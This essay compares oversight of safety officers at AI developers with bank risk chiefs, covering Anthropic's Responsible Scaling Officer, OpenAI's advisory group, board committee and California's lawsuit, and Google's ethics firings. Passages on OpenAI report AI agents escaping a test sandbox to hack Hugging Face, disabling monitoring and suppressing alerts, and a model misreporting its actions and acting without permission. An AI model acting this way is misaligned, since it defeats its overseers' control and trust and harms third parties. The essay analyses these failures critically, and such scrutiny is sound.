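The bank had bought most of those bonds before the vacancy began, while it still had a risk chief. The vacancy may have mattered more for how the bank responded as interest rates rose. Selling the bonds early, or paying to protect against further rises, would have meant accepting a loss or a lower profit, so somebody had to press executives to do it. The senior risk staff could have done so, and may have tried, but people covering a vacant post usually have less authority than a permanent chief. If any of them hoped for promotion, they also had a reason not to annoy the executives who might influence the choice.

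The Basel principles call for a risk chief but set no limit on how long the post may stay empty, and their disclosure rule applies when a bank removes its risk chief. A bank can instead negotiate a departure and describe it as a resignation or a planned transition. A board that wanted less scrutiny could also search slowly for a successor without dismissing anyone.

In June 2023 Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a bill that would require large banks to have a chief risk officer and to notify regulators when the post becomes vacant. Regulators could then ask who was doing the work and how long the search would take, but notice alone would not make the bank more careful. A stricter rule could limit the new risks a bank takes until a successor arrives. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to delay major releases while the top safety post was empty. Executives would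 then have a good reason to fill the post quickly, but they might choose the candidate who seemed least likely to object.

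## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose work resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer. The officer approves the development and release of models and receives employees' complaints that the company has broken its own safety policy. The two people known to have held the post were co-founders with senior executive jobs, the kind of combination that the Basel Committee advises large banks to avoid.

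The officer's authority comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Under the policy, Anthropic assesses what its models could do or help people do, such as make biological weapons, and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

### Six duties in one post

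Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Suppose the engineer whose team skipped a test works at Anthropic, and the officer approved the release without knowing the test was missing. The engineer's complaint could involve all six duties.

| Duty | How the complaint could involve it |
|---|---|
| Proposing changes to the policy | The officer could propose loosening the rule that the team broke |
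| Approving development and deployment decisions | The officer approved the release |
| Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy | The officer may have cleared the contract that set the launch date |
| Overseeing implementation, including resources | The team may have skipped the test because it had too few people |
| Receiving and addressing reports of noncompliance | The officer would normally receive the complaint |
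| Interpreting the policy | The officer could decide that the policy did not require the test |

Most of these duties fit together. Whoever oversees the policy needs to hear about breaches, and someone who knows it well should answer questions about its meaning. The main conflict is between approving releases and handling complaints about them, because the officer would be reviewing their own decision. European data protection officers are not allowed to do this.

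The officer's power to interpret the policy makes this conflict harder to detect. An officer who wanted to avoid embarrassment could rule, perhaps sincerely, that the test was optional, without having to bury the complaint. Version 3.4 leaves room for such a ruling. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy relies instead on strong arguments about risk, and reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is still strong without one test.

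The officer makes the largest decisions jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors.

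The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both must approve a decision, the officer can veto it, which a purely advisory officer could not do. But an officer who reports to the chief executive in another job would be vetoing their own boss's decision.

Some decisions also need approval from the board and the trust. Anthropic might argue, for example, that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already offer the same help. When an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who judges whether an argument played a major role. In practice, the chief executive and the officer would probably make that judgment first, and so decide whether their own decision needed further approval.

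### Reporting the skipped test

The engineer could begin by asking informally whether the skipped test broke the policy. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it revised its noncompliance policy internally in February and published the revision on March 24. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

That is useful when the rules are this flexible, but Anthropic's commitments to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply only once it receives a report, and an inquiry doesn't count as one. If someone reassured the engineer informally, the directors might never learn that the question had come up.

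An informal inquiry to the officer also differs from a talk with an ombudsman, because asking someone with the officer's authority might give the company notice of the skipped test, even if nobody had filed a report.

The engineer can make a formal report through an anonymous hotline that runs on NAVEX software. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), these reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An Anthropic employee who described an earlier version of the system wrote that people could file from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and log in later to add evidence or answer questions. The same employee conceded that when only one person could have known the facts, the company can do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

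AIWI points out that the hotline policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other legal violations and misconduct under separate policies that it had not published. An engineer whose manager skipped a test the Responsible Scaling Policy requires and also falsified an expense claim would have to make two complaints under different rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting improvements. Neither seems designed for an employee who is afraid to accuse someone of misconduct.

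When Anthropic receives a report, it must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document the report and its findings. Version 3.4 does not specify who investigates. Because addressing reports is one of the officer's duties, the officer would presumably investigate or choose who does.

The board receives a quarterly update on reports of possible noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate. This rule is valuable because the officer cannot keep a complaint from the directors simply by rejecting it. If Anthropic substantiates a complaint and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. A complaint that the officer dismissed because the test was optional would not meet that standard. The directors might then first hear of it almost three months later, with the model in public use all that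 time, and how much they learned would depend on the update's detail.

### If the complaint is about the officer

Anthropic has anticipated part of the conflict. Employees can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The engineer's report might not trigger the second rule. The engineer would be accusing a team of skipping a test, and the officer's part in the release would come up only if somebody asked who had approved it. If the report went to the officer by default, the officer would decide whether to ask. Anthropic could close this gap by treating any complaint about an approved release as a complaint about the officer. The wording also does not expressly stop the officer from receiving a copy of a report about their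 own conduct.

Complaints about the chief executive are a harder problem, because he approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer, but the rule about sending complaints to a director mentions only the officer. The rule also does not say which director. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board with his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who chairs it. In the employee's account of the earlier system, she was responsible for complaints that staff escalated to the board, so an engineer's complaint to a director could still go to an executive.

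Complaints could go to better recipients. The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither works for Anthropic's management, but the governance section of version 3.4 states no role for the committee in complaints.

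### The co-founders who held the post

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief technology officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, then took over. Kaplan apparently still held both jobs in early 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, listed the chief science officer among those who could veto big advances, a power Anthropic's policy gives to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

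A chief science officer has a professional interest in building powerful models and may manage the researchers who skipped the test. But such an officer can judge whether skipping the test mattered without taking the team's word for it.

Version 3.4 calls the officer "a designated member of staff" and commits Anthropic to maintaining the position. Its governance section does not specify who appoints the officer, for how long, who can remove them, or whether Anthropic must announce a removal. The Basel principles cover most of these points for chief risk officers at banks. Anthropic's management presumably appoints and removes the officer, under the board's general oversight.

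This weakness matters less while a co-founder holds the post. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Kaplan held about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026 and McCandlish about 243 million. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) equates 846.8 million shares with about 5 percent of the company, so each man owned roughly 1.4 percent, which would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Neither has to worry about an expiring contract, as FAO's ombudsman did, and a chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss a co-founder for being too careful.

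But that wealth also gives the officer a very large financial interest in the company's success. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which reduces the conflict, but the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion. If a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1 percent, the officer would lose about $40 million even after the pledge.

The protection also depends on who holds the role. A later officer hired from outside Anthropic would probably have a much smaller stake and much more reason to fear dismissal, and nothing in the governance section would compensate for that.

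### Other people's access to the evidence

Some of the policy's safeguards work even if the officer makes a mistake or hides one. Anthropic must share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the minimum covers fewer than 4 percent of them. Even so, if a Risk Report described the skipped test as complete, an engineer with access to that passage could cite it as a written falsehood.

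The safeguard takes few resources, but it depends on somebody complaining. Anthropic has promised to provide protection from retaliation for people who report concerns, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

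The trust's power to request a review is probably the best check on the officer's judgment, because the policy requires Anthropic to carry out the review even if the officer does not want it. But the trust may not know when to request one. It receives regular briefings on Risk Reports, but the quarterly updates on complaints go to the board. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can ask follow-up questions, but the policy does not guarantee them the raw test records, so they could fail to notice that a test listed as done was not.

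Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. This may help the company find weak arguments, but Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own product.

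### The yearly review and the shortfalls of 2024

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could check whether someone recorded the engineer's complaint and included it in the board's quarterly update, but they would not decide whether the officer was right to reject it. Anthropic does not promise in the governance section to publish the findings, and its update log, which runs to May 2026, contains no results from such a review.

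The log does include what Anthropic found when it reviewed its own compliance in October 2024:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It changed its tests of how well models work autonomously without first updating the policy, which an ambiguous rule may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
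- In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required for more powerful models.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders would have been unlikely to notice a three-day delay. The third is more serious than the first, because a test that does not draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

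Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval encouraged rushed, lower-quality work, which is believable. But a company that doubles a deadline it has just missed will look as if it is excusing itself, even when the change is sensible. Under version 3.4, the officer who oversees compliance also proposes changes to the policy, together with the chief executive. The board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish what it changed, so outsiders can at least see which rules became looser.

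### The trust, the founders and the board

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. The trust holds one special share, which pays it nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The trust has only indirect power over the officer. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it presumably cannot dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer either. Trustees who believed the officer was approving unsafe releases could ask for an external review, urge the directors to act and, if that failed, replace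 the directors. The threat of replacement is powerful, but carrying it out would be a slow way to deal with a single bad release.

Just before the offering is complete, Anthropic will issue a single share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

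McCandlish and Kaplan are both among the seven, so a co-founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer would help elect some of the directors who oversee the role. The trust's majority is important because the founders cannot choose most of the board.

The trust did not hold that majority this fall. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong written before the share filing, counted seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected). Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If these two groups had split over whether to remove the Responsible Scaling Officer, he would have decided whether to keep the person who approves Risk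 Reports with him. The trust could restore its majority by filling the vacant seat.

Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees Lichtenberg describes are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. A fifth seat was empty. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* includes AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four is best known for it. Bernanke's experience should help him recognize a weak risk officer, but the trustees would probably need the outside reviewers for more technical questions, such as whether one skipped test made a model dangerous.

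Mowshowitz also writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under the filing, employees other than the co-founders will receive special shares that carry votes only on limited matters. The trust's independence may therefore depend on whether employees would side with it in a serious dispute with the founders. Many might do so over safety, although they also own shares that could lose value if a launch were delayed.

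### Criticism and replies

The policy's most criticized change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were not ready. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

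The argument has some force. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and the company remains free to pause at any other time. But if Kaplan was still the Responsible Scaling Officer in February, the person responsible for enforcing the old limit was publicly defending its removal. An officer may honestly conclude that a rule is bad, but employees who disagreed would have had reason to wonder how hard that officer would have enforced it.

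Mowshowitz's broader objection is that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so the policy depends on trusting the company and is a plan rather than a set of commitments. He counted the veto points for executives, the board and the trust among the parts that seem to matter. If he is right about the rest, the officer's independence matters more than it did under the older versions, because deciding whether a risk argument is strong enough leaves much more room for bias than checking a fixed deadline.

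In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the loss of the pause commitment among his complaints about Anthropic. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that included supporting a California AI safety law, filtering biological content aggressively, delaying the release of a model called Mythos, and putting about 5 percent of the company's stock into a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly.

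These choices are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for safety. But the leaders made them voluntarily, and the officer's independence would matter most when the leaders wanted to go ahead. Better evidence of that independence would be a release that the officer blocked against the chief executive's wishes, or a complaint that the company upheld about a model the officer had already approved.

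## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board safety committee

Several bodies at OpenAI divide the work that Anthropic gives to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff test a model, a Safety Advisory Group judges the results, the chief executive or a delegate decides on the release, and a committee of directors can overrule that decision. Nobody has to investigate a release they approved themselves, but the chief executive also controls who sits on the advisory group.

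### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive," such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. If the model is over a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI would prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group then recommends release,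 requests more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.

If the Capabilities Report had no result for the skipped test, the group would probably ask for it, but if the report listed the test as done, the group might never find out that it was skipped. Employees may request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, so the engineer could catch the false entry.

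| Body | Who appoints it | Who sits on it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Management | Specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | Nothing directly |
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Leaders from across OpenAI, for one-year terms | Nothing directly |
| "OpenAI Leadership" | The company's board appoints the chief executive | The chief executive or a delegate | Any release |
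| Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Directors of the Foundation | A release |

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said research leads for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

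Testers inside product teams may spot problems sooner because they sit beside the engineers, but their promotion may depend on the person whose launch their tests could delay. Reporting to Jain would reduce that pressure, though Jain is also part of management.

### Advice that the chief executive can do without

The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether an unclear case falls under the framework. This power matters because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. On releases, however, the group only advises, and the framework expressly denies it the ability to "filibuster." The chief executive can decide without the group's participation, even when there is no emergency.

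The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who wanted a favorable recommendation would therefore need only a sympathetic chair.

The Safety Advisory Group's members are company leaders, so they presumably have other jobs. Those jobs help them understand the models, but a research manager in the group could have to judge a model that their own staff built. The framework doesn't name the members or exclude people with a stake in the launch. The Basel Committee's advice on bank risk chiefs is stricter.

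In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which rates AI developers, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then have something like the veto over loans that some bank risk chiefs have. This would be a large change, but it would achieve less than it seems to if the chief executive still picked the group's members.

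OpenAI has added reviews since July, when it disclosed that models under test had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. This is a weaker commitment than the framework's, which has the group review every release the framework covers.

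The framework itself is also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite followed signs that a model called Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. The framework's strictest rules therefore applied for the first time while OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold.

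The advisory group reviews changes to the framework, and leadership makes the final decision. In 2024, OpenAI promised that the board committee would approve a new, unified safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document written to meet legal requirements, the committee receives material updates "for oversight." By contrast, Anthropic's board must approve each change to the company's policy.

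The process can still stop a model. This fall OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal testing. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It is encouraging that researchers' objections led to a cancellation, but the case does not show what would happen if Altman disagreed with them.

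### The board committee after the restructuring

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) reported that Altman was one of four leaders of the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He would have been reviewing advice about his own decisions. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee without him. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

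The committee's power grew over the next year. In 2024, it could delay a release "along with the full board." In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own. That October, the Delaware attorney general's statement gave the committee power to stop a release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

That statement was part of a bargain over OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had been examining the plan, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that they obtained. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26 percent of the company. The foundation can appoint the company's directors, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) explains,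 and can also remove them.

Two of the concessions directly affect the committee's independence:

- **Separate directors.** According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board, starting within a year of the restructuring.
- **Mission before profit.** Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

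The Delaware minimum is low because it lets every committee member except the chair sit on the company's board, and so help run the business whose releases they review.

California's rule stops a director from defending a risky release by arguing that it will make money. But a director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The rule also applies to directors, while the chief executive or a delegate makes the first decision on a release.

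Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. A director who says this on arrival is unlikely to approve releases automatically, but he can judge only the evidence that reaches him.

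### Caputo's proposal

In October 2024, Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, argued in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's board relied on the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group to learn of dangers, while the chief executive controlled who served on them. If the Preparedness team found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors might then have no reason to use their power to intervene, however independent they were.

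His model was the independent government agency. The president cannot dismiss the leaders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without cause. Their 14-year terms are staggered, so one president cannot quickly replace them all, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities instead of relying on Congress. This makes it hard for a president to force an economic boom before an election.

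Caputo proposed three similar protections for OpenAI's testers and advisers. The board would ratify their appointments, they would be protected from removal, and a fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Their authority would still come from the board, which would check that they did the job.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains none of these protections, and its appointment rules seem slightly less protective than before. Caputo described the chief executive choosing the advisers in consultation with the board, but the 2025 text mentions no consultation. Members serve for a year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Even the FAO ombudsman's two-year contract was longer, although an adviser who loses a seat at OpenAI presumably keeps their regular job. The May 2026 document refers back to the same appointment rules.

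OpenAI also did not create a separate fund. Leadership provides the resources for the framework, so the people under review control the reviewers' budget. The OpenAI Foundation is another possible source of money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience," a program that includes model safety. But its main asset is a stake in OpenAI, valued at around $130 billion in March, so a safety finding that hurt the company would also hurt the Foundation. The Foundation would have to sell shares and set the proceeds aside to meet Caputo's condition.

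OpenAI has done better on board-level oversight, which Caputo thought necessary but insufficient. He feared that becoming a for-profit company would weaken even an independent committee, but the committee survived and the two states strengthened its legal position. He also wanted safety staff to report directly to the board. OpenAI has promised the committee regular contact with them, which would let a director ask about a missing test without going through the chief executive, though executives still give the formal briefings.

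### How well the comparison with agencies holds

One of Caputo's two objections to his own idea was that protected advisers would slow decisions and use resources that could go toward AI's benefits. He accepted this as a drawback of regulation, and a delay of a few weeks does seem acceptable if the alternative is a risk of thousands of deaths. A more serious problem is that advisers who are poor at the work would be hard to replace, a complaint that German employers could also make about data protection officers. Fixed terms, with dismissal for incompetence as well as misconduct, would limit that problem.

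The other legal objection was based on *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for the sole director of a federal consumer agency. Caputo also acknowledged a wider trend against independent agencies. The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a private company from protecting its own advisers. The concern behind it is that unelected officials can obstruct an elected president. Caputo replied that a president serves the public, whereas a company's desire for profit can conflict with the public good. If so, the case for protecting advisers from removal is stronger in a company than in a government.

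The comparison is weaker on how long such protections last, because OpenAI's leadership can rewrite the Preparedness Framework, while a president cannot repeal the statute that created an agency. Caputo's protections would be harder to remove if they were in the company's bylaws, or in an agreement with an attorney general that OpenAI could not change alone.

### The board that removed Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Bret Taylor became chair of the new board.

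Caputo concluded from the episode that oversight by directors needs support from protected staff inside the company. He cited Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, who thinks that internal safety bodies will not last unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. But the episode also suggests a weakness in Caputo's proposal, because if directors guarantee the advisers' jobs and a chief executive can outlast the directors, the guarantee may disappear when they leave. Caputo conceded that institutions alone might not be enough.

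However, delaying a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and would give investors and staff less reason to revolt. A board might also find it easier to defend its decision by citing a written warning from protected advisers than by complaining about a chief executive's lack of candor. Delaware is now entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, so it would be harder to replace the directors suddenly without scrutiny from the state.

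### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight." He blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its AI agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

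Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

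These allegations concern testing, which comes before the Safety Advisory Group's usual review. Under the 2025 framework, a planned release or a major internal deployment normally triggered that review, though OpenAI could apply the same process to a model in development if it foresaw a severe risk. The group could therefore have reviewed every release properly and still missed the danger in July. OpenAI now requires a review before employees use a model, which covers an earlier stage but would not by itself stop an escape during training or testing. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent such escapes.

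OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incident, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also announced agreements the week of the lawsuit to let outside assessors work inside its labs. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of secrecy, but it is less convincing on whether the company missed warnings before July, because all of these steps came afterward.

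The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the nonprofit whose committee oversees safety may have to answer for the company's conduct. Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each, the total would be only $400,000, although it could count them differently. The orders he wants would matter more. They would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins such an order, OpenAI's leadership could not override it as it can override the Safety Advisory Group.

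## Dismissals and departures of ethics and safety staff at Google and OpenAI

Employees who study or test AI models for harm usually have no special protection from dismissal. In California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, an employer can generally dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. When such an employee leaves after a dispute, the public often learns only what each side chooses to disclose.

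### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google research team that studied the harms AI can do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with several coauthors in 2020, argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, use a lot of energy, learn prejudices from their training text and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. The paper criticized a technology that Google already relied on in its search engine.

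In November, Google's managers told Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied that unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, she would agree on a date to leave. She also told colleagues on an internal mailing list to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. On December 2, a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation and was ending her employment immediately because of her message to the list. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

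Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that Google had received the paper one day before its deadline, although it required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Both men could be right, since a company can have a sensible rule and enforce it only against an unwelcome paper. Google did not publish the reviewers' comments, so outsiders could not judge them. The conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

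Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. Axios had reported that she used automated searches of her work messages to look for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said its review found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. If Google's account is accurate, she broke a rule that most companies would enforce. But an employee who suspects retaliation has few ways to collect proof without accessing confidential files. This is a good reason to have someone outside management collect it.

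The same day, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. It did not publish the findings, though Dean acknowledged that the company should have handled the matter with more sensitivity. Google announced a new procedure for sensitive departures, more staff for employee retention, and diversity goals in senior executives' performance reviews. It also promised to change how it reviewed research papers and put Marian Croak, a vice president who reported to Dean, in charge of about 100 people working on responsible AI. None of the announced changes protected ethics researchers from dismissal or gave them a reporting line to the board.

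### What ethics staff told interviewers

Gebru and Mitchell were unusually prominent, and their experience might not be typical. Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 people whose work included bringing AI ethics into technology companies' products. They described three obstacles:

- **Launches.** Companies organized their work around releasing products, so ethics rarely took priority.
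- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded progress that they could count, and the results of ethics work are hard to count.
- **Reorganizations.** Frequent changes of teams cost ethics staff the knowledge and relationships they relied on.

The study found that individuals who raised ethical problems took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. In the case of the skipped safety test, the manager could show that the team had met its launch date, while an ethics adviser who wanted the test could only point to a harm that might never happen.

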